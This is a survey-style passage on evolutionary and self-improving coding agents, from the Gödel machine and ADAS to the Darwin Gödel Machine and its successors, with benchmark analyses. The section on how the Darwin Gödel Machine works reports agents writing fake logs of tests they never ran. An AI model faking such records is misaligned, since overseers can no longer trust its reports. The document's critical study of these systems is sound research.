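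Even when building on earlier programs helps, a simple way of doing it may be enough. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search designs with a baseline that always edits the best program found so far. The comparison covered 12 combinations of language model and problem and used more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was significantly better than the baseline overall after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the full OpenEvolve-style versions, with islands and a MAP-Elites archive, ranked lowest. With five runs per design, the study could have missed small advantages. Some designs did well on particular problems, so it helped to start several, stop the weakest partway through and give their remaining budget to the others. This raised the average score from 84.4% for the baseline to 85.8%.

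These results seem to conflict with those from novelty search and POET, where archives were valuable. One possible explanation is that a language model can rewrite a whole program in one step, so it may escape a local optimum without an archive of stepping stones. The problems may also be less deceptive than the hard maze.

Rankings based on one run are also unreliable. In an earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), one of three systems ranked last on the cloud data task when each had a single run, but first when each had 40 runs and only the best counted.

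Researchers also cannot tell from a high score what kind of improvement the search found. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had previously deleted. In the mathematical runs, a typical winning program was only six edits from the starting program, although the search ran for 100 iterations.

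On programming contest problems, gains on the public tests sometimes failed to carry over to the hidden tests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's changes raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606.

The case for evolution is therefore strongest when solutions improve through many steps that build on earlier ones. For other problems, much of the success comes from the language model, the evaluator and how people frame the task. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are just as valuable either way, since a procedure with 48 multiplications works however the search found it.

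### Agents that write agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses the same kind of search to design AI agents. The candidates are scaffolds around a language model. A simple scaffold might run the model five times on the same question and return the most common answer. A more complicated one might have one copy of the model solve the problem and another check the solution for mistakes.

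Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a meta agent to write new agents:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function, using ready-made code for tasks such as calling a language model.
3. It reviews its design twice to check that the idea is new.
4. The search program tests the agent on sample problems. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix it.
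5. The new agent and its score enter the archive.

The meta agent looks for interesting new designs as well as high-scoring ones, much as OMNI looks for interesting tasks. It can combine parts of several earlier agents or try something unrelated. But testing is expensive because each agent has to answer many questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a typical run of 30 generations tests about 50 agents, at a cost of about $300.

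With so few questions per agent, luck can decide which one scores highest. Suppose 50 agents would all get 50% of questions right in the long run, and the search tests each on 100 questions. Their scores will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points, and the highest score will average about 61%, although the agent that gets it is no better than the rest.

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect when they used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling to design agents for a mathematics competition. The winning agents' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the 2024 questions used to choose them and the 2025 questions used to test them. When the researchers instead asked the model each question several times and took a majority vote, accuracy fell by about five points and was higher on the 2025 questions than that of any winning agent. When they retested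 the most promising candidates on more questions before choosing a winner, independent sampling found an agent about as good as a majority vote of ten answers.

Some earlier systems had already changed part of their own search. ELM retrained the model that proposed its mutations, and AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts. ADAS comes closer to self-modification because it uses a meta agent to design other agents, but the meta agent's own code never changes, and none of the new agents replaces it as the designer.

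## From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine, 2003 to 2025

The meta agent in ADAS stays the same however good its designs become. A system that could rewrite all of its own code, including the code that produces the rewrites, would not have this limit. But it could also damage itself, and a mistake in the rewriting code could spoil every later change, so it needs a way to decide which changes to accept. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that such a system accept only changes it can prove beneficial, while the self-modifying agents of the 2020s test their changes instead.

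### Accepting only proven improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program with two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the whole program. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The program contains axioms, which are statements its proofs can assume to be true. The axioms describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, the program's own initial code and any assumptions about the environment. They also define the utility, a number that measures how well the machine does over its lifetime. Computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, lowers the utility.

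The proof searcher generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form, where u is the expected utility:

u(switch now) > u(keep the current program)

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites that might turn up later. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. One rewrite would double that rate, for a total of 200 points, but delete the proof searcher. If the axioms imply that ten more hours of searching will produce a rewrite that triples the original rate, waiting would yield 10 + 90 × 3 = 280 points. The machine cannot prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching.

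For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the alternatives include only rewrites that this particular searcher would find, and the proof depends on the axioms being correct.

The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It doesn't have to calculate exact utilities to prove that a change is worthwhile. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time needed to make the change.

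### Why the proofs are out of reach

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about such rewrites either. However, people often adopt a change without proof because it works in tests.

Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, and gives the longer ones less time. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique made of n instructions gets about K⁻ⁿ of the total time. With ten instructions in the language, a technique 20 instructions long would get about one part in 10²⁰. The searcher is optimal in a standard sense that ignores constant factors, but a factor this large could require more computing time than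 is realistically available. The machine could switch to a faster searcher after proving it better, but it would first have to find that proof with the slow one.

For a modern AI agent, even writing suitable axioms would be extremely hard, because the agent's performance depends on a language model with billions of weights and on tasks that nobody has fully described. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool. It sounds useful, but it may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

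Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also relied on trials. It periodically undid a learner's changes to itself if they had not led to faster gains in reward. But trials are noisy, so a useless change can look good by luck. If a system tests 80 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept four of them on average.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between proofs and ordinary trials. The method accepts a change only when there is statistical evidence that it helps, and limits the risk of error over the whole run instead of for each change separately. A stricter limit lets through fewer useless changes but also rejects more real improvements.

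### Early agents that edited their own scaffolds

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution to some task and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions and returns the best. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

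Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a function that rates an improver by the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. STOP can change only the improver, which is the scaffold around the frozen model.

In the main experiment, the solutions were programs that had to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over successive rounds. Some of the improvers GPT-4 wrote used genetic algorithms, though it hadn't been told to use evolutionary search. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse.

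Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The margin was large on a logic problem called 3-SAT (75.1% against 21.2%) but small on an assignment problem (22.1% against 20.6%). They warn that an improver that does better on tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built Gödel Agent, a single agent that both solves tasks and modifies its own logic. They gave it high-level objectives instead of a fixed procedure for improving itself. Unlike the Gödel machine, it does not have to prove that its changes help. The researchers present their experiments mainly as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. They also suggest that such an agent may lose the ability to understand and improve its own code as it grows more complex.

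In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe SICA, a programming agent that can edit its entire Python codebase, including its prompts, without a separate meta agent. They wanted SICA to become faster and cheaper to run, as well as to improve its benchmark score.

SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub that people have confirmed are solvable. For each task, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem. Tests that the agent cannot see then check whether its changes solve the problem.

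### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) combines this kind of self-editing with an archive of earlier agents. Zhang and Hu developed it with Jeff Clune and others at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI.

The archive begins with one simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them, which works only on whole files. The search then repeats these steps:

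1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, for a total of 60. If it solves more than 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140, for a total of 200.
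5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

Each run lasts 80 iterations and produces one new agent per iteration. The stages in step 4 save money, because testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Having the search program do the testing is also important, because agents sometimes wrote fake logs of tests they had never run, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

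Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages including Python, C++ and Rust. The DGM first tests an agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the agent solves over 40% of the first 10.

The diagnosis in step 2 sometimes starts from a goal that the DGM's designers wrote instead of a failed task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), which examined the DGM's public logs, describes three such goals for SWE-bench. One tells the agent to stop submitting answers that change no code. The others concern randomness in the model's output and conversations that grow too long for the model. When all three are available, the program chooses one of them about 58% of the time and a failed task otherwise.

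The DGM replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests and, unlike that design, also keeps changes that make the agent worse. An agent can enter the archive without beating its parent. Its score affects only how often the search program chooses it as a parent.

The agents can edit their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the frozen model. They also can't change the archive's rules, the parent selection, the tests or the diagnosis step. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the diagnosis step's fixed, hand-written instructions limit the DGM outside coding. The DGM's designers say the search process could in principle evolve too, but that this might take vastly more computation.

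### Choosing a parent

The search program gives each agent a weight and picks parents at random in proportion to these weights:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks that the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which rises with the score. The second falls each time the agent produces another working child. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

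| Score | Working children | First factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

Without the second factor, the best agent would have a 75% chance of being chosen. Once it has four children, the factor makes it less likely to be chosen than an agent that solves far fewer tasks. Every agent in the archive can still be chosen unless its score is perfect.

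Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but the program, unlike novelty search, never compares how two agents behave. An agent almost identical to its parent gets the full bonus as long as it has no children.

### What the agents changed

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, though some closed-source agents did better. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%, well above the score of Aider, a popular coding agent that had been in development for over a year.

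Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the original. They made the agent:

- try again if its answer changed nothing or changed only test files
- view selected lines instead of a whole file
- replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file
- summarise the earlier conversation when it became too long for the model
- collect up to three solutions, test them and choose the best
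- look at its earlier solutions and their test results before trying again

Most of these edits are ordinary software engineering. Some also use more computation, since the original agent made one attempt at each task and the final agent can make three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Giving the original agent three attempts would show how much of the improvement came from extra attempts rather than better tools.

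Two agents on the path to the best one, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their later descendants beat every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues see these two as stepping stones that a search building only on the best agent would have missed. This is plausible, but a single test is noisy. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically vary by about six percentage points, so a slightly lower score may not mean that the agent had become worse.

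A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### Removing the archive or the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three altered versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, much as the fixed meta agent does in ADAS. A greedy version kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The third had no archive and always edited its latest working agent.

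| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores in this table come from the small set of tasks used during the search, so they differ from those on the full benchmark.

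Much of the improvement did not require self-editing. When the original agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM. Self-editing may account for the rest, but the runs differed in cost. Although all the versions had the same number of iterations, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench runs without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full DGM.

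The version without an archive is a poor test of whether stepping stones matter. It replaces each agent with its latest working child, even if the child is much worse, so removing the archive also removes all selection by score. Almost any evolutionary search would do badly under this rule. The greedy version is a fairer comparison because it still selects by score and changes only the choice of parent. It finished about 10 points behind the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot, which supports giving weaker agents a chance to reproduce.

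### Using the agents with other models and tasks

If the edits are generally useful, they should still help when a different language model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in both the original agent and the best agent, then retested both.

| Benchmark | Model | Original agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
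| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this strongly, especially those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the Polyglot gains of about one point could easily be chance. The Polyglot edits may mostly have corrected weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

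On Polyglot, the choice of model also mattered more than the whole search. The original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the best evolved agent scored with o3-mini. On SWE-bench, later systems have beaten the evolved agent's score before they even began to improve themselves, probably because they used stronger models. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists systems that started at about 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

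The edits transferred better between benchmarks. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the original agent. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises also did much better than the original in the other languages. These results are good evidence that the search found more than task-specific tricks.

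### How far to trust the scores

The SWE-bench comparison uses a single run of each version. Rong He simulated such runs using the success rates and noise measured in the public logs. In nine out of ten simulated runs, the best score fell between 37% and 65% for the DGM, and between 31% and 59% for the version in which the original agent made every edit. The real scores, 50% and 39%, are both within both ranges, so another pair of runs could easily show a much smaller gap or even the opposite order.

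The evidence from Polyglot is better, because Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on it. The DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 28% to 30% scored by the greedy version and the version without self-editing. However, those two versions still had only one reported run each.

The search also selected agents on the same tasks used to report their scores, which favours lucky agents and can inflate the measured gain. On Polyglot, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the small set of tasks used in the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, nearly a third less.

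The 50% on SWE-bench comes from the 200 tasks of the last testing stage. Of these, 153 involve the web framework Django, and the rest involve Sphinx or Astropy. The subset does not seem unusually easy, because OpenHands scored 51.0% on it and 53.0% on all of SWE-bench Verified. But an agent that evolved mainly on Django tasks could have adapted to Django specifically.

Another possible problem is that o1 had access to the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure, so it could have passed on answers to particular tasks. It was instructed to suggest improvements that would work in any repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers in the logs and edits.

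### Whether better programmers make better edits

The DGM's designers assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because both consist of editing code. Sakana AI states this assumption as a finding. If it were true, each generation could make better changes than the last.

The assumption is weaker on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. The agents ran on o3-mini during the Polyglot tests but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edited their own code. A change that helped o3-mini solve exercises could therefore raise an agent's score without making Claude better at editing. Even SWE-bench tests fixing a known fault in someone else's software, which is a different task from deciding how to improve an agent, and the DGM leaves much of that decision to o1.

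Rong He used the logs to check whether the diagnosis worked as intended. The search program picks at random which of the parent's failed tasks o1 sees, so if the diagnosis guides the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Of the 145 edits that could be checked, 12 fixed the task o1 had seen, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test had about a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points. The edits may still have been useful, because o1 was told to suggest general improvements, and an edit that helps with every task equally would show no such advantage.

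Most edits, however, had little net effect. On SWE-bench, a typical DGM edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, and the average score rose by 1.1 points per edit. Rong He then simulated DGM runs in which edits had no effect on average but their effects varied as much as those of the real edits. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, almost exactly the DGM's actual result.

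The simulation shows that the DGM's search could have reached 50% by ordinary evolution, producing good and bad changes about equally often and selecting the good ones. The improvement would still be real, since some of the simulated edits were helpful and the search kept building on them. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so it cannot show that the DGM actually improved this way.

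In the logs, edits by higher-scoring agents also did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell as the run went on. Self-editing probably helped by producing working agents more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit.

This difference grew during the runs. With self-editing, the share of working agents rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. With the original agent as editor, it fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall shares were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the original agent. Agents that edited themselves apparently kept up with changes in their own code, while the original agent increasingly broke the code it was editing. More working agents give selection more to choose from, but if 43% of attempts already succeed, even perfect editing would multiply the number of working agents by only about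 2.3.

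## Changing how agents improve themselves, late 2025 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) left two problems unsolved. It chose parents mainly by their test scores, although a high-scoring agent may not have good descendants. It also let agents rewrite their own code but not the diagnosis step that determined what to change. Several later systems choose parents differently or base each edit on more evidence. *Hyperagents* goes further and makes the procedure that proposes changes part of the evolving code.

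### Judging agents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, describe a method, HGM, that they first released in October 2025. It judges an agent by the results of its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = S/(S + F)

S is the number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed, and F is the number they have failed. Suppose the initial agent has two children, P and Q, which have two children each, and the search has tested each of these six descendants on ten tasks.

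| Agent | Parent | Own result | Result with descendants | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | initial agent | 6 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| P1 | P | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| P2 | P | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Q | initial agent | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Q1 | Q | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Q2 | Q | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A rule based on individual scores would prefer P to Q, but the clade scores favour Q. HGM does not simply pick the highest clade score, because a score from a few tests may be luck. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, which represents the success rates that are plausible given the tests so far, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent:

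draw ~ Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1, when Q's draw beats P's about 94% of the time. When half the budget is left, τ is 2 and Q's draw beats P's more than 98% of the time. The search therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the most promising clades near the end.

HGM also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM immediately tests every new agent on at least ten tasks, regardless of its early results. HGM runs one test at a time and favours agents that have done well themselves. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents.

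Wang and colleagues link this method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which accepts only changes it can prove beneficial. They prove that a system could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew the expected score of the best agent that each clade would eventually contain. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every edit takes the same resources and that searching for proofs takes none. The last assumption removes the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine. HGM also only estimates the expected score, by averaging over the clade instead of looking ahead to its best member, so the theorem motivates the measure but doesn't guarantee that it works.

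To test the measure, Wang and colleagues used correlations to calculate how well each system's selection measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and the Polyglot programming exercises. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests.

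| Selection measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' success only weakly. HGM's measure predicts it better, but has the advantage of including test results from some of those descendants. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant, so the measure was not predicting its own data. Even so, it can make such a prediction only after an agent has had several children.

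The final agents' scores differed less than the correlations did. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three searches began at 40.0%. SICA reached 50.0%, the DGM 53.3% and HGM 56.7%, so HGM beat the DGM by two tasks. HGM also beat the DGM by about two tasks on Polyglot, 30.5% to 27.1%. The difference in computing time was larger. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the DGM used 1,231 and 2,385, partly because HGM can run many tests and edits at the same time.

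In a longer search with 8,000 tests, HGM raised an agent running on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on all of SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues compared this agent with SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. With the same language model, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and SWE-agent 39.6%, a difference of one task. This result supports their claim that HGM can match human design, but it doesn't show that HGM does better.

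*Beyond the Node* (2026), which applies the idea to designing algorithms for optimisation problems, argues that the clade score should give distant descendants less weight than children, because a distant descendant's success depends more on recent edits. If the weight halved with each generation, a child's results would count half as much as the agent's own and a grandchild's a quarter as much.

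### Learning from more than one failure

HGM changes which agent gets edited, but each edit still starts from one agent's failure on one task, as in the DGM. The archive holds much more information, including how other agents handled the same task.

In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents share their experience. Each sees both agents' past code changes, plus a failed task from each and a log of what happened. Each parent then edits its own code to produce one child. The search picks parents by multiplying an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four most similar agents. An agent that scores 60% with a novelty of 0.1 gets 0.19, while one that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.2 gets 0.22 and ranks higher. Unlike the DGM's bonus for having few children, this rule compares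 agents' behaviour.

Their method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 71.0%, while a baseline built like the DGM reached 56.7% with a similar number of agents. On Polyglot, their method reached 88.3% and the baseline 68.3%. Both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third or half of the run. The comparison between them is still fair, but the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is partly due to the better model. The baseline's 56.7% is unrelated to HGM's identical score, which came from another model and only 60 tasks.

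*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the sharing to the whole population. Before each edit, a language model compares how all the agents tested on a task handled it and which earlier edits helped. In the 17 records for one task, ten agents had submitted no code change, and allowing more retries had not reliably fixed this. The comparison led to an edit that made the agent check for a missing code change before finishing.

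With the same models, starting agent and schedule, this method scored 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 68.9% for the two-parent method, and 96.7% on Polyglot, compared with 90.8%. It also used fewer tokens in total. Each of its runs reached a higher best score during the search than any run of the two-parent method, but there were only two runs of each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot.

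A population of agents can solve more tasks than its best agent can, and this gap motivated Yan and colleagues. In one run of the two-parent method, the agents together solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best agent alone. Some of this gap would arise by chance. If 20 agents each had a one-in-ten chance of solving a task, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, even if they all had the same skills.

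*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but adds two kinds of edit. Besides learning from one failure, an agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. Comparison should narrow down the cause of a failure. If one failure could be due to the agent's search tool, editor or testing code, and another to its editor or memory, a common cause would have to be the editor.

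Comparing branches serves the same purpose in MGM as crossover. The failing agent reads a log of the other agent's attempt and works out how to add the useful behaviour to its own program. Because MGM does not splice the two agents' code together, it does not have to match up corresponding parts of the parents, which NEAT had to do.

Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same starting agent, language model and budget of 200 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM raised the agent's score from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM raised it to 78.3%, a lead of three tasks. On 60 Polyglot tasks, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%. The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on other benchmarks without further changes. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the starting agent solved 16.7%, HGM's agent 13.3% and MGM's 26.7%.

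Removing either of MGM's new kinds of edit lowered its Polyglot score to roughly HGM's level. It scored 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between branches. The second version scored lower than HGM despite having a kind of edit that HGM lacks, so scores probably vary by at least a few points between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single budget and few independent runs.

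### Spending less on evaluation

Testing agents usually takes more compute than any other part of these searches. A search could use less by predicting which edits are worth testing. HGM cannot do this because it gives each untested agent a random draw that does not depend on the agent's code.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) fitted a simple formula that predicts an edited agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. At each step, a language model proposed eight edits and the search tested only the one with the best predicted score. Fitting the formula required testing 96 edits, which took at least about two-thirds of the budget. For the same total number of tests, HGM could try 144 new agents on Polyglot, while the new method tried 24 after fitting.

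The new method had a higher average score than HGM in all four combinations of model and benchmark, with 12 runs for each combination. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, it scored 87.0% with GPT-4o, compared with 85.1% for HGM. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the true difference could be zero. The formula's predictions were only weakly related to the actual scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, but they can still be useful because they replace a random choice among eight edits.

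Darzi and colleagues report that AIDE², a 2026 system from the company Weco, still tests each rewrite of itself with a hidden evaluation before accepting it.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the search altogether. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes several improvements.
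2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Ordinary scripts discard copies that do not run or lack required functions.
4. The model reads the remaining copies, decides which improvements work well together and builds them into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes a stricter set of checks.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE improved the starting agent from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, so ELITE came within two tasks of both while skipping all the task tests. It also finished 8.8 times as fast as the DGM and 3.2 times as fast as HGM. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that check whether agents work, performance collapsed.

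ELITE gained nearly as much as the other systems without keeping an archive or selecting by score, which casts some doubt on the evolutionary explanation of their success. On this benchmark, a large part of the improvement probably came from the language model's ability to find weaknesses by reading code. That ability may not be enough when the weaknesses show up only in use.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

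It is tempting to line these systems up by their final scores, but the language models, tasks and starting agents all differ. These four results on SWE-bench Verified show how much that matters:

| Search | Model that runs the agent | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| HGM (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | same 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% |
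| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | same 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | larger set | 20.0% | 71.0% |

Before any evolution, Liu and colleagues' agent solved more of the 60 tasks than Wang and colleagues' agent did at the end of its evolution. Darzi and colleagues changed only the model, keeping the method and tasks the same. On 145 Polyglot tasks, HGM's agent scored 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.7% with GPT-4o, a larger gap than almost any between search methods.

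Comparing gains instead of final scores can still mislead, because ten points are easier to gain from 20% than from 85%. Scores on small task sets are also noisy, typically varying by about six points either way with 60 tasks. A fair comparison needs repeated runs of both methods with the same model, starting agent, tasks and budget.

Scores are even harder to compare when the test evolves too. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the search also replaces its evaluators, so each version's scores during the search come from its own evaluator. Finding out which version is better therefore requires a separate, fixed test.

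### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. That assumption doesn't help when the task is not programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) points out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls a language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The search follows the DGM's loop but has no separate diagnosis step. Each parent's meta agent looks at the code, earlier test results and the number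 of rounds left, then decides what to edit.

The rule for picking parents is close to the DGM's, but it compares each score with the average of the current top three instead of a fixed 50%. If that average is 60%, an agent that scores 50% gets a factor of 0.27 for its score, compared with 0.5 under the DGM's rule. Hyperagents can change their prompts, tools, memory and number of model calls, but in the main experiments they cannot change the language model, the tests, the number of rounds or the rule for picking parents.

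On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had designed them for programming. Their median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

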